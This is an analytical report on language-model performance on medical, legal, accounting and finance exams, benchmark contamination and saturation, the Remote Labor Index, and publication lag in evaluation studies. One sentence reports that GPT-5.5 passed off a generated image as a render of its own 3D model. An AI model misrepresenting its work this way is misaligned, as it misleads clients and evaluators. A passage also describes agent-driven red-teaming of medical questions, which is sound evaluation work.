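GPT-4o did better on Level I, scoring 85.4% on an 89-question mock exam in *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024). Level II scores rose sharply with reasoning models. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025), GPT-4o scored 59.6% on Level II and o1 scored 89.3%, a gain of 1.73 in log-odds. This is slightly more than the gain of 1.49 between GPT-4o and o1-preview on MedQA.

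The fullest comparison is by Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, who used 980 mock questions from all three levels and retested the older models alongside the new ones. These are the scores with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 64.4% | 48.3% | 52.3% | 44.4% |
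| GPT-4 | 80.9% | 69.9% | 65.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 73.9% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 75.0% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 92.6% | 86.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0% | 92.0% | 80.3% | 92.0% |

The exams had changed since 2023. Calculation questions fell from 42% of the old Level I set to 22% of the new one. But GPT-4's question-only score was nearly the same on both sets, at 73.3% and 73.2%, so easier questions can't explain the rise. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, question-only scores rose by 2.2 in log-odds on Level I and 2.6 on Level II.

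### Why Level III took longer

For a while, there was little data on how models did on Level III of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam, which combines multiple-choice questions with short essays. Callanan and colleagues left it out in 2023 because they would have needed experts to grade the essays. Mahfouz, Callanan and colleagues tested it in *The State of the Art of Large Language Models on Chartered Financial Analyst Exams* (2024). The leading models passed Levels I and II but failed Level III because of the essays. GPT-4o got 63.4% on the multiple-choice questions and 46.2% on the essays.

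In July 2025, Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues reported clear passes in *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*. They gave 23 models 60 multiple-choice questions and 43 essay questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, came first with 79.1% overall, against an estimated pass mark of 63–65%. Reasoning models averaged 73.1% on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 69.4% for the others. The gap was about three times as wide on the essays, which had held models back, at 73.7% to 61.9%.

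Essay scores also depend on the grader. Shetty and colleagues had both GPT-4.1 and a certified CFA grader mark all 989 answers. They gave the same score to about 70% of the answers, but the human gave 5.6 points more on average. For the essays GPT-4.1 had written, the human's grade of 68.5% was above the pass mark and the model's grade of 54.4% was below it. The researchers suspect that GPT-4.1 gave lower grades because their prompt told it to grade strictly.

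It is hard to say when a model could first pass Level III. GPT-4o failed in 2024, but its August 2024 snapshot passed when Patel and colleagues retested it on newer mock exams, scoring 66.7% on the essays. They credit the different exams and a better snapshot, though using o4-mini as the grader may also have affected the result. If the later result is right, a model that could pass Level III was on sale eleven months before Shetty and colleagues reported a pass.

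Essays can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 missed 25% of the multiple-choice questions on Level III, compared with 7% of the Level II questions. Some of those errors could come from ambiguous questions or a faulty answer key. On twelve questions about performance measurement, ChatGPT and GPT-5 each missed nine, while GPT-4 missed only four. Patel and colleagues took their Level III exams from a commercial publisher to stay close to earlier studies, whereas their Level I and II questions came from CFA Institute.

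The essays had been harder than the multiple-choice questions for every model, but by the end of 2025 Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 92.0% on the essays and 80.3% on the multiple-choice questions. The 92.0% may be too high, because AI graders tend to reward long answers and no human checked these grades.

### The four professions compared

The table gives the month in which each result appeared, or for MedQA the month by which researchers had tested the model.

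| Exam | First failing result | First pass | First score above 90% | Months from fail to pass | Months from pass to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: MedQA | Sep 2020, search-based system, 36.7% | Dec 2022, Codex, 60.2% | Nov 2023, GPT-4 Turbo, 90.2% | 27 | 11 |
| Law: bar exam | Dec 2022, GPT-3.5, 50.3% (MBE only) | Mar 2023, GPT-4, 297 of 400 | none in these studies | under 3 | – |
| Accounting: CPA | Jan 2023, GPT-3.5, 14.4% (one section) | May 2023, GPT-4 with help, 78–91.5% by section | auditing section only, May 2023 | 4 | – |
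| Finance: CFA Level I | Oct 2023, ChatGPT, 58.8% | Oct 2023, GPT-4, 73.2% | by Dec 2025, several models | 0 | at most 26 |
| Finance: CFA Level II | Oct 2023, ChatGPT, 46.6% | Oct 2023, GPT-4, 61.4% | Dec 2025, GPT-5, 94.3% | 0 | 26 |
| Finance: CFA Level III | Nov 2024, GPT-4o, 54.8% | Jul 2025, o4-mini, 79.1% | none; best about 86%, Dec 2025 | 8 | – |

Much of the variation in these dates comes from when researchers ran the tests. GPT-4 was the first model to pass the bar exam, the CPA exam and CFA Levels I and II, so all four became passable in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch. The GPT-4o snapshot that scored 90.6% on CFA Level I dates from August 2024, sixteen months before the result was published.

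The gaps in the 90% column for law and accounting also reflect a lack of testing, because the bar and CPA studies stop at GPT-4. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores rose by about 1.8 in log-odds on MedQA and by more on the CFA exams. A gain of 1.8 on the MBE would raise GPT-4's score from 76% to about 95%. This estimate is extrapolated from other exams, but it is a better guess at what current models can do than 76%.

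Comparing the same models across exams shows real differences between the professions. The next table compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on six tests. The results for the written German medical licensing exam come from *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| German medical licensing exam | 58% | 85% | 1.4 |
| MedQA | 50.8% | 78.9% | 1.3 |
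| MBE | 50.3% | 76% | 1.1 |
| Four accounting certifications | 53.1% | 69.6% | 0.7 |
| CFA Level I | 58.8% | 73.2% | 0.65 |
| CFA Level II | 46.6% | 57.4% | 0.4 |

The new model improved about twice as much in medicine and law as in accounting and finance. Guessing explains a little of the difference, because CFA questions have three options and MBE questions have four. Correcting for lucky guesses leaves gains of about 1.4 on the MBE and 0.9 on CFA Level I, so most of the gap remains.

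Weak arithmetic is the most likely cause. GPT-4 had much more knowledge than GPT-3.5 but still made calculation errors, which is why tools helped it so much on the accounting exams. That weakness is largely gone in reasoning models. In Patel and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 made no mistakes on 55 quantitative methods questions at Levels I and II. It did worse on professional ethics, missing four of 24 questions at Level II.

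Essay questions delayed AI models in passing the CFA exams but not the bar exam. GPT-4's strong score on the multiple-choice section of the bar exam (the MBE) could make up for weaker essays in the combined score, and the researchers graded those essays themselves. CFA graders award points for specific items in a marking scheme, so a fluent answer that misses them earns little.

Access to real questions affects how much a pass means. NCBE sells official practice exams (the set Bommarito and Katz used cost about $300), and states publish their pass marks, so anyone can check what a bar exam score of 297 means. CFA Institute doesn't release past exams. Callanan and colleagues based their pass marks partly on scores that candidates had posted on Reddit, and GPT-4 beat their Level II pass mark by 1.4 points.

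## How much of the rise reflects better models

A model's exam score can rise without the model becoming much more capable, for example because it saw the questions in training or is good at exploiting the multiple-choice format. Scores can also understate progress once a test is too easy for the best models. These distortions mostly affect how high the scores are, and explain much less of the rise from one generation to the next.

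### GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it said the model scored around the top 10% of examinees on the bar exam. NCBE publishes no percentiles for the whole exam, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for a source and found that the closest match was a chart for the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, which places a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But February examinees are a weaker group, and many are retaking the exam. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat examinees and 284 first-timers.

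Martínez then compared GPT-4 with stronger groups, first-time examinees and people who passed. An Illinois chart covers July examinees, but nobody publishes first-timers' scores separately, so Martínez estimated them. The estimate assumes a bell curve centred on 287.6, twice the first-timers' average on the multiple-choice half, with a spread inferred from New York's pass rate. For people who passed, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark.

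| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| February examinees | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July examinees | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time examinees | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time examinees who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile for the last group, but its tables give the 45th.)

GPT-4's score is 298 in every row, but its percentile falls because each group contains fewer weak examinees than the one above it. The last row includes only first-timers who passed. About 62% of all first-timers score below 298, including the 31% who score below 270 and fail. Excluding those who fail leaves 69 of every 100 first-timers, and GPT-4 outscores 31 of them, or 45%.

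Martínez also checked the score by running the multiple-choice section 50 more times. GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the original 75.7%. The average fell to 70.9% when the prompt only asked it to answer the question, and rose to 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples.

The essay score is less certain. Katz and colleagues had no official marking guide and no training as bar exam graders. They compared GPT-4's essays with good answers that Maryland publishes without their scores. If their grading was nine points too generous, the essays would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile among first-timers, although GPT-4 would still pass in most states. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so* reports that the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion.

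The choice of comparison group matters much less for the trend, provided both models are compared with the same group. Among first-time test takers, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 62nd, a rise of 60 percentile points, compared with 80 in OpenAI's figures.

Percentiles are a poor scale for measuring trends because examinees bunch together in the middle. Among first-time takers of the bar exam, going from 270 to 300 lifts an examinee from the 31st percentile to the 64th, while going from 330 to 360 adds only ten percentile points. If each new model scored 30 points higher than the last, progress measured in percentiles would seem to slow down sharply.

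### Questions the models may have seen

Researchers can check how much contamination inflates a score by testing the model on an exam written after its training ended, since it can't have memorised those questions. If it scores about as well as on older exams of similar difficulty, memorisation explains little of the older scores.

A lower score on the new exam is harder to interpret. The exam may be more difficult, which human candidates' scores can show, or it may cover guidelines that changed after the model's training ended. A high score isn't perfect proof of skill either, because examiners sometimes reuse or adapt old questions.

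Doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists in Spain take specialty-access exams to compete for training places. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) gave 839 questions from the January 2026 exams to GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models, all released by December 2025. They ran GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and tried two prompts with every model and effort level, for a total of twelve configurations.

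GPT-5.2 with high effort scored highest, at 94.8% overall. On the medical exam it got 202 of 203 questions right, while the average candidate got 65.3%. It scored 97.1% in pharmacy, 92.4% in psychology and 90.5% in nursing. The pharmacy and nursing scores are probably a little low, because the researchers gave the models the image questions on those exams without the images.

GPT-3.5 scored roughly 51% on the medical exam in an earlier study, so scores rose about as steeply on these annual exams as on the public question sets. García-Hidalgo and colleagues warn that the date alone doesn't rule out earlier exposure to the same or similar questions. But exact copies are an unlikely explanation for a near-perfect score, because they would have had to enter the training data before candidates sat the exam.

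Superficial clues don't explain the scores either. A simple statistical program that used features such as the length and position of each option got 34.4% right, about the same as always choosing the longest option. After the researchers adjusted for difficulty, the models did not do clearly better on the questions this program could solve.

The models and human candidates differed in which questions they tended to get wrong. Across 828 questions, the correlation between the share of candidates and the share of model configurations that answered correctly was 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty. Part of the mismatch comes from the models' high scores. All twelve configurations answered 668 of the questions correctly, so the results don't show which of those questions were harder for the models.

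To allow for this, the researchers simulated models that were simply much stronger candidates, and got a correlation of 0.63. The real data had 147 questions that every configuration got right but fewer than half of the candidates did, while the simulation predicted about 51. One likely reason is that a model can recall a fact few candidates remember as easily as a well-known one.

A model that scores 95% is therefore not equivalent to a human with the same score, and a model that reaches a pass mark set for humans doesn't necessarily have the abilities of a human who passes. This difference matters little when judging whether newer models are better than older ones.

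On some tests, scores fall when the material is new. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns recent case reports from medical journals into sequences of questions that follow a patient from first assessment to long-term care. In a pilot study, GPT-5 scored 45.0% on cases published before its training data ended and nearly ten points lower on later ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to both contamination and outdated knowledge, but this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

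Even if memorization caused the whole gap, it would account for about 0.4 in log-odds, compared with a gain of 3.15 from GPT-3.5 to o1-preview on MedQA. MedQA could be more contaminated than case reports, but o1-preview's gain over GPT-4o was almost as large on the Japanese licensing exam, which o1-preview could not have seen in training, as on MedQA. Contamination probably raises scores on old public tests somewhat, but it can't account for most of the rise.

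### Harder versions of the same questions

Multiple-choice options help anyone who can rule out the wrong ones. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing some of that help. They collected over 38,000 questions from exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists, and tested 21 models on the original and altered versions.

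Many of the original questions list several statements and offer options such as "1 and 3". The researchers removed those options and required the model to name every true statement, with no partial credit. They did the same for questions with options like "answers C and D are correct". In another group of questions, they replaced the right answer with "None of the answers is correct".

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
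|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.1% | 22.9% | 44.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.4% | 21.9% | 42.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 74.0% | 40.0% | 34.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 77.3% | 47.0% | 30.3 |

The best model, Qwen 3.5 122B, lost about 30 points. Some of that loss only reflects a harder test. A random guess among five options has a 20% chance of being right, but a guess at which of five statements are true has about a 3% chance, because there are 31 possible combinations. Partial knowledge also helps less. Someone who is sure of three statements can often eliminate all but one of the original options, but may get no credit for the altered question. Doctors would lose points too, and without their scores on the altered questions nobody can tell how far 47% is from a professional standard.

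Contamination doesn't seem to explain the drop. Lasik and colleagues tested six models for signs that they had seen the questions, and found roughly the same low levels for the 2015, 2020 and 2026 exams. But their method detects exposure to the questions and could miss exposure to the answers.

If newer models lost more than older ones when questions were altered, the rise on the original questions would partly overstate how much models had improved. Qwen 3.5 122B, from 2026, led Llama 3.3, from December 2024, by 10 points on the original questions and by 24 on the altered ones, which were harder. In log-odds, its lead roughly doubled, from 0.51 to 1.09. The two models come from different developers and differ in size, so the gap may not be due to model generation alone, and the study included no flagship GPT or Claude models.

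The same study also shows that poor test design can understate a model's ability. An earlier prompt for these exams contained a sample answer, which made some models more likely to choose that letter. With a simpler instruction and output restricted to valid answers, Qwen 3.5 9B's average on the unaltered exams rose from 42.9% to 63.1%.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) went further, using AI agents to search for changes that would make a model fail, a practice known as red-teaming. Nature Health published it in July 2026 as *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*. For each model, the researchers took 100 MedQA questions that it had answered correctly. An attacking agent then altered each question for up to five rounds, adapting to the model's replies. It could, for example, reverse the question, add wrong options, insert irrelevant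 details or change a vital sign to an impossible value. Under these attacks, 94% of the previously correct answers became wrong.

That figure comes from a test that started only from right answers, so the results could only get worse, and a single failure in several attempts counted against the model. It is therefore not equivalent to a MedQA score of 6%. If each attempt had an independent 43% chance of fooling the model, for example, 94% of the answers would have failed after five attempts. The most robust model, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69%, which corresponds to about 21% per attempt on the same assumption.

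The attacks therefore measure how easily a determined adversary can mislead a model. This matters in a hospital, where records contain errors and irrelevant details, but it differs from the share of questions a model can answer.

In the same study, Pan and colleagues also tested a milder change, which allows a fairer comparison. Before the attacks, they told the models that more than one option could be correct, and the median score fell from 86% to 80%. Four reasoning models, o3, o4-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, stayed above 90%, while three others, including Llama 4 Scout, lost more than a third of their score. The top scorers did not lose the most, although they should have if high MedQA scores came mainly from familiarity with the format.

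Both studies give good reason to distrust a 90% score as a measure of how reliably a model can use its medical knowledge. But stronger models' scores mostly fell less when the questions changed, so the studies cast much less doubt on whether models improved.

### How a ceiling hides progress

Saturation has the opposite effect on the trend. Suppose a model's true log-odds of a correct answer rise by exactly 1 with every generation, and that 3% of the answer key is wrong, so that even a perfect model gets only 97%. This invented example shows what an evaluator would see:

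| Generation | True ability, log-odds | Measured score | Rise in points | Rise in measured log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 48.5% | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | 70.9% | 22.4 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2 | 85.4% | 14.5 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 92.4% | 7.0 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 4 | 95.3% | 2.9 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 5 | 96.4% | 1.1 | 0.27 |

Progress never slows in this example, yet the last gain in points is only a twentieth of the first. Converting to log-odds removes most of the distortion in the early generations, but at the end the measured log-odds rise by 0.27 instead of 1 because of the faulty answers.

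MedQA scores since o1-preview look much like the last two rows. The models have kept improving on harder diagnostic tests, which suggests that the ceiling explains at least part of the slowdown.

Writing new questions solves the problem of contamination, but new exams can still be too easy to rank the leading models. The Spanish exams already were when García-Hidalgo and colleagues published their results, only months after the exams were written. All twelve configurations answered the same four-fifths of the questions correctly, so only the remaining fifth could separate them. GPT-5.2 scored between 93.8% and 94.8% across prompts and levels of reasoning effort, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 93.4% or 94.3%, depending on the prompt. These differences are within the margin of error.

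### From exams to work

Even a real improvement on exams may not carry over to a job. *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) tried to measure the connection in medicine by collecting 702 evaluations of 85 language models from 168 studies and comparing the results with the models' scores on standard question sets. MedQA scores predicted the results best, with a correlation of 0.59, while their average correlation with scores on other medical question sets was 0.81.

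MedQA scores predicted performance well in diagnosis, treatment and clinical knowledge, but less well in answering patients, managing their care as a whole and extracting information from records. Models specially trained on medical text did no better in the clinical evaluations than general models of similar size, even though developers often aim such training at question sets like MedQA.

The true correlation with practice could be lower than 0.59, because 66% of the "clinical" evaluations were multiple-choice tests. It could also be higher. The average task compared fewer than four models, and Kim and Yoon had to estimate 42% of the medical benchmark scores because nobody had published them. Both would add noise, which tends to lower a correlation. The literature search ended in January 2025, so the results mostly concern models older than current reasoning models.

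The Remote Labor Index tests paid work more directly. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, developed it with the data company Scale AI. It consists of 240 freelance projects that took professionals a total of more than 6,000 hours, according to *Remote Labor Index* by the research group Epoch AI. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's, and a majority must find it at least as good for it to pass, according to the scoring rules of Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm.

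When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. By then, models had been passing the bar exam for two and a half years. GPT-5.2 scored 94.8% on the Spanish exams but 2.5% on the index.

Scores then rose quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave new results for three models, the best of which was Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. In November, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and reported 41.3% for it and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

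| Results published | Best model | Projects done to a professional standard | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | best agent at launch | 2.5% | −3.66 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | −1.67 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | −0.35 |

In log-odds, the score rose by about 3.3 in thirteen months, or 0.25 a month, compared with 0.15 a month for MedQA scores between GPT-3.5 and o1-preview. So the 2.5% score was a poor basis for predicting that agents would stay useless for paid work. Scoring 95% on an exam didn't show that they could already do that work, either.

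Better models account for only part of this rise as well. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a full desktop computer with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The centre found that this loop improved the results, but it didn't retest the older models in the same set-up, so it is unknown how much of the rise came from the set-up.

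Human grading removes one possible source of inflation. The centre also built an AI judge and adjusted the judge's standards to match human grades on earlier models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and gave Claude Opus 4.8 more than twice its human score. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but would have made the trend look far steeper. The judge's scores were too high partly because checking such work requires opening the files in professional software, which agents still do badly. In one project, GPT-5.5 had passed off an image from an image generator as a view of its own, much cruder 3D model.

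The index also covers only some kinds of work, including architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis, so it can't show how well a model would do a doctor's or an accountant's job. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect models to become more useful in practice as their scores rise. But they note that each project is well defined and largely self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

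## Where the delay between a model's release and a published result arises

Gabashvili found that the newest model in a study of language models is typically about ten months old when a journal receives the study, and that the journal takes another four or five months to publish it. Peer review therefore accounts for the smaller part of the delay. Individual papers vary a great deal, though, as the histories of three well-known ones show.

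### Three papers from release to publication

*Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* by Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), which found that ChatGPT scored near the USMLE pass mark, was about as quick as research gets. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the preprint of the same title (2022) was online by 21 December. In those three weeks, eight people typed about 350 questions into ChatGPT in three formats, opening a new chat each time. Two doctors graded the answers independently, and a third settled 21 cases on which they disagreed.

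PLOS Digital Health published the paper on 9 February 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Even with such fast publication, the model tested in the paper remained OpenAI's newest for less than five weeks after the journal version appeared, and for twelve weeks after the preprint.

Katz, Bommarito and colleagues started even earlier. They released their bar exam results on the day OpenAI launched GPT-4, so they must have tested the model before the public could use it. The journal version came out in 2024, when GPT-4 was at least nine and a half months old and OpenAI had already released GPT-4 Turbo. The whole delay between the model's release and journal publication came after the testing, which is unusual.

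Liévin and colleagues added newer models to their paper in December 2022 and September 2023, before the journal Patterns published it in March 2024. The December update depended on a trial programme for Codex, and the September update required a budget of 2,000 hours on graphics processors.

Without that last round, the newest models in the paper would have been about two years old at publication instead of seven to eight months. The earlier Codex results were still at least 14 months old by then, and other teams had already reported much higher scores for GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2.

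| | Kung and colleagues | Katz and colleagues | Liévin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest model tested | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
| Release of that model | 30 November 2022 | 14 March 2023 | July 2023 |
| End of testing | by 21 December 2022 | by 14 March 2023 | by September 2023 |
| First version of the paper | December 2022 | March 2023 | July 2022 |
| Journal version | 9 February 2023 | 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
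| Model age in the journal | 10 weeks | at least 9½ months | 7–8 months |
| Publication lag | 7–10 weeks | at least 9½ months | at least 5 months |

### How long journals normally take

Academic journals were slow to publish long before language models. *The Publishing Delay in Scholarly Peer-Reviewed Journals* (Björk and Solomon, 2013) found that the average time from submission to publication ranged from about 9 months in chemistry to 18 months in business and economics.

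*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) takes more recent figures from three studies from 2017 to 2022, for the fields in which researchers often test language models.

| Field | Median days from submission to publication |
|---|---|
| Education | 231 |
| Medicine | 189 |
| Coding | 155 |
| Scientific reasoning | 97 |

For law, they used their overall default of 180 days. These delays are mostly shorter than those from 2013, but part of the difference may come from comparing medians with averages, because a few very slow papers raise an average.

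The median editorial delay in Gabashvili's collection is 137 days. More than three quarters of its publications concern health, where 189 days is normal, so journals don't seem to handle studies of language models more slowly than other work.

### Model age at publication

Gabashvili gathered studies that compared general-purpose language models with one another, with people or with a reference standard. The studies came from four systematic reviews and from new database searches. The final set has 1,845 publications from January 2023 to 28 November 2026: 1,622 journal articles, 143 preprints, 77 conference papers and 3 book chapters. A preprint and its later journal version count as two publications because readers get the results at two times.

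The median model age at publication was 474 days, or 15.6 months. The middle half of the publications ranged from 284 to 721 days.

| Year | Publications | Median model age, days | 90th percentile, days | Published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 190 | 246 | 365 | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 497 | 482 | 654 | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 426 | 557 | 996 | 91.9% |
| 2026 (to November) | 732 | 531 | 1,295 | 97.0% |

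The 2023 figure is low partly because a model launched in late 2022 could not be much more than a year old in 2023. Gabashvili's sources also changed. The systematic reviews supplied 177 of the 190 publications from 2023 but only 8 of the 732 from 2026. The median has levelled off since 2025 even among publications found through searches alone, at 537 days in 2025 and 523 in 2026, so the change in sources doesn't explain the levelling off.

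The longest delays kept growing. In a tenth of the 2026 publications, even the newest model had come out about three and a half years earlier. The median age did not keep rising, but the share of publications that appeared after a successor's release did, probably because developers now replace their models sooner. A successor's release doesn't make a result wrong, and Gabashvili did not check whether the successors did better on the same tasks.

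The median model age was 14.2 months among the 1,426 health-related publications. Kim, Landman and Sundaram (2026), whom Gabashvili cites, found the same median in a separate analysis of 5,343 medical papers.

### Before and after a journal receives the paper

When a journal printed the date it received a manuscript, Gabashvili could split the model's age at publication into the model's age on that date and the editorial delay that followed.

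Of the 1,622 journal articles, 556 had a usable receipt date. Gabashvili excluded 11 of them because their newest model came out after the journal had received the paper. In the remaining 545, the median model age at receipt was 299 days and the median editorial delay was 137 days. Model age at receipt exceeded the editorial delay in 77% of the articles, and only 25 articles spent a year or more at the journal.

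The two medians add up to 436 days, which is less than the median of 504.5 days for all journal articles. The figures differ partly because medians don't necessarily add up, even though each article's two intervals add up to its total delay. The larger figure also includes the two thirds of articles without a receipt date.

The same split shows when the tested models lost their place as their developer's latest. Gabashvili could identify a successor for 538 of the articles:

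| When the successor came out | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the journal received the paper | 398 | 74.0% |
| Between receipt and publication | 96 | 17.8% |
| Not before publication | 44 | 8.2% |

The first two rows contain the 494 articles published after a successor model's release. For 398 of them (80.6%), the successor was already out when the journal received the paper.

Gabashvili also examined why some articles test much older models than others. For each year, Gabashvili compared the quarter of articles whose models were newest at publication with the quarter whose models were oldest.

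| Average days | Youngest quarter | Oldest quarter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model age at receipt | 126 | 732 | 606 |
| Editorial delay | 94 | 207 | 113 |
| Model age at publication | 220 | 939 | 719 |

Of the 719-day gap between the two groups, 606 days, or 84.3%, had built up before the journals received the papers. The share of a typical paper's own delay that comes before submission is lower, at 57% in the youngest quarter and 78% in the oldest. The share of the gap is higher because model age at receipt varies by years, while editorial delays usually vary by months.

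These results may not represent all the articles, because only a third had receipt dates and the journals that print those dates may be faster or slower than the rest.

The receipt date is also the one recorded by the journal that finally published the paper. If another journal held the manuscript for five months and then rejected it, those five months count as time before submission. Peer review as a whole therefore accounts for more than 137 days of the delay, though nobody knows how much more.

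The most serious gap is that Gabashvili had no record of when the testing happened. If a model was 299 days old at receipt, researchers could have tested it when it was new and then spent ten months grading and writing, or they could just as easily have chosen a nine-month-old model and finished the study in four weeks. Faster work could shorten the delay substantially in the first case, but by less than four weeks in the second.

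Few papers give the date on which the models were tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came before testing and how much came after. Gringras and Salahshoor searched the full text of 4,757 papers and found a test date in only 18.4% of them (28% in medicine and 5% in coding). They had to assume a date for the rest. Their estimate of how far the tested models trail the best available ones falls by about three quarters if they assume that testing took place a year before publication instead of on the same day.

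### How much preprints shorten the delay

The median model age was 218 days for preprints, 504.5 days for journal articles and 509 days for conference papers. Much of the gap between preprints and journal articles comes from the editorial delay, which preprints skip. To exclude that delay, Gabashvili compared model age when authors posted a preprint with model age when a journal received a manuscript.

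| Year of posting or receipt | Preprints, median days | Journal manuscripts, median days |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 142 | 179 |
| 2024 | 226 | 403 |
| 2025 | 307 | 412.5 |
| 2026 (to November) | 228 | 302 |

Preprints tested newer models than journal articles did in every year, although the 2025 figure rests on only 17 preprints. After adjustment for the year and for how Gabashvili had found each publication, the difference in model age was 109 days (95% confidence interval 66 to 152). Peer review at the publishing journal can't explain this difference, which was already there before that review began.

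The comparison doesn't show that posting a preprint would save any particular team 109 days, because the preprints and journal manuscripts are mostly different studies by different people. Teams that post preprints may work faster or follow new releases more closely.

In a fuller analysis that also adjusted for which model each study tested, the difference between preprints and journal manuscripts was no longer statistically significant. This would be expected if preprints have an advantage mainly because they test newer models. Two studies of the same model in the same year can't differ much in model age, so the adjustment would remove most of that advantage.

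Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a similar pattern in medical research. Preprints tested models about 1.1 quarters newer than those in other empirical studies. Among studies of model families that developers were still updating, the difference was only 0.09 quarters and not statistically significant. They conclude that the choice of model matters more than how long the research takes.

Their evidence is weaker than it looks, however. They seem to date each model family by its latest release, so a study that names only "GPT-4" counts as recent even if it used an old version. This would make the delays look similar across studies of active families, even if some studies took much longer than others. The comparison also covers only the 36% of preprints that named a model in the title or abstract.

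The benefit of a preprint is easier to measure for a single paper. The ChatGPT preprint made its results available seven weeks before journal publication, and the GPT-4 bar exam preprint did so at least nine months before.

### Causes of the delay before submission

The evidence is weak for researchers' common explanation that the work itself takes up the time before submission, particularly when people have to grade the answers. Gabashvili compared 60 studies that relied on human graders with 205 that used automatic scoring. When the papers were received or posted, the median age of the models was 314.5 days with human graders and 261 days without. After adjustment for the year, the field, the model and other factors, the human-graded studies used models about 16% older, but the confidence interval ran from 21% younger to 69% older.

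That interval is too wide to rule out a real effect, and Gabashvili could classify the grading method in only 40% of the studies. But human grading doesn't have to be slow, since Kung and colleagues completed two rounds of medical grading within three weeks.

More complex studies did not use noticeably older models either. The median model age was 265.5 days for basic evaluations, 296.5 for intermediate ones and 275 for complex ones. Formatting is an even less likely cause of the delay. Gabashvili cites a survey that found researchers spent a median of 14 hours formatting each manuscript, a tiny fraction of 299 days.

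Ethics approval is a plausible cause of delay for studies that involve patients or medical records. Gabashvili lists it as a possible cause but doesn't measure its effect. It should matter less for exam studies, since practice questions involve no patients.

Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that cost and limited access keep researchers on older models, but did not measure either. Cost is unlikely to be a major obstacle for a single multiple-choice test, since even the o1-preview run on MedQA cost about $500. It could matter more for studies with many models or repeated runs, or for researchers who have no budget and rely on free accounts.

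Access to models clearly affected some of the papers above. Katz and colleagues could publish on GPT-4's launch day only because they had the model early, and Liévin and colleagues needed the trial programme for their Codex experiments. These two cases don't show how often a lack of access delays other researchers.

The best-supported cause of the delay is that researchers choose models that are no longer the newest. Gringras and Salahshoor found 746 papers that stated a test date and used a model with a known capability score. In the median paper, the best model tested was already less capable than the best one publicly available on the test date, so some of the delay arose before testing began.

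Researchers also rarely add newer models after submitting a paper to a journal. Of the 556 articles with receipt dates that Gabashvili examined, only 11 (2%) included a model released after the journal received the manuscript, and some of those 11 may have incorrect dates.

None of this explains why researchers choose older models. Some may want to compare their results with earlier studies, or to test the version a hospital uses. Others may not know that a better model is available. Without test dates, it is also impossible to say how much of the typical 299 days comes from this choice and how much from the work that follows.

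### What faster peer review could achieve

If every journal published papers on the day it received them, the typical article in Gabashvili's sample would appear about four and a half months sooner. The share published after a successor model's release would fall from 92% to 74%.

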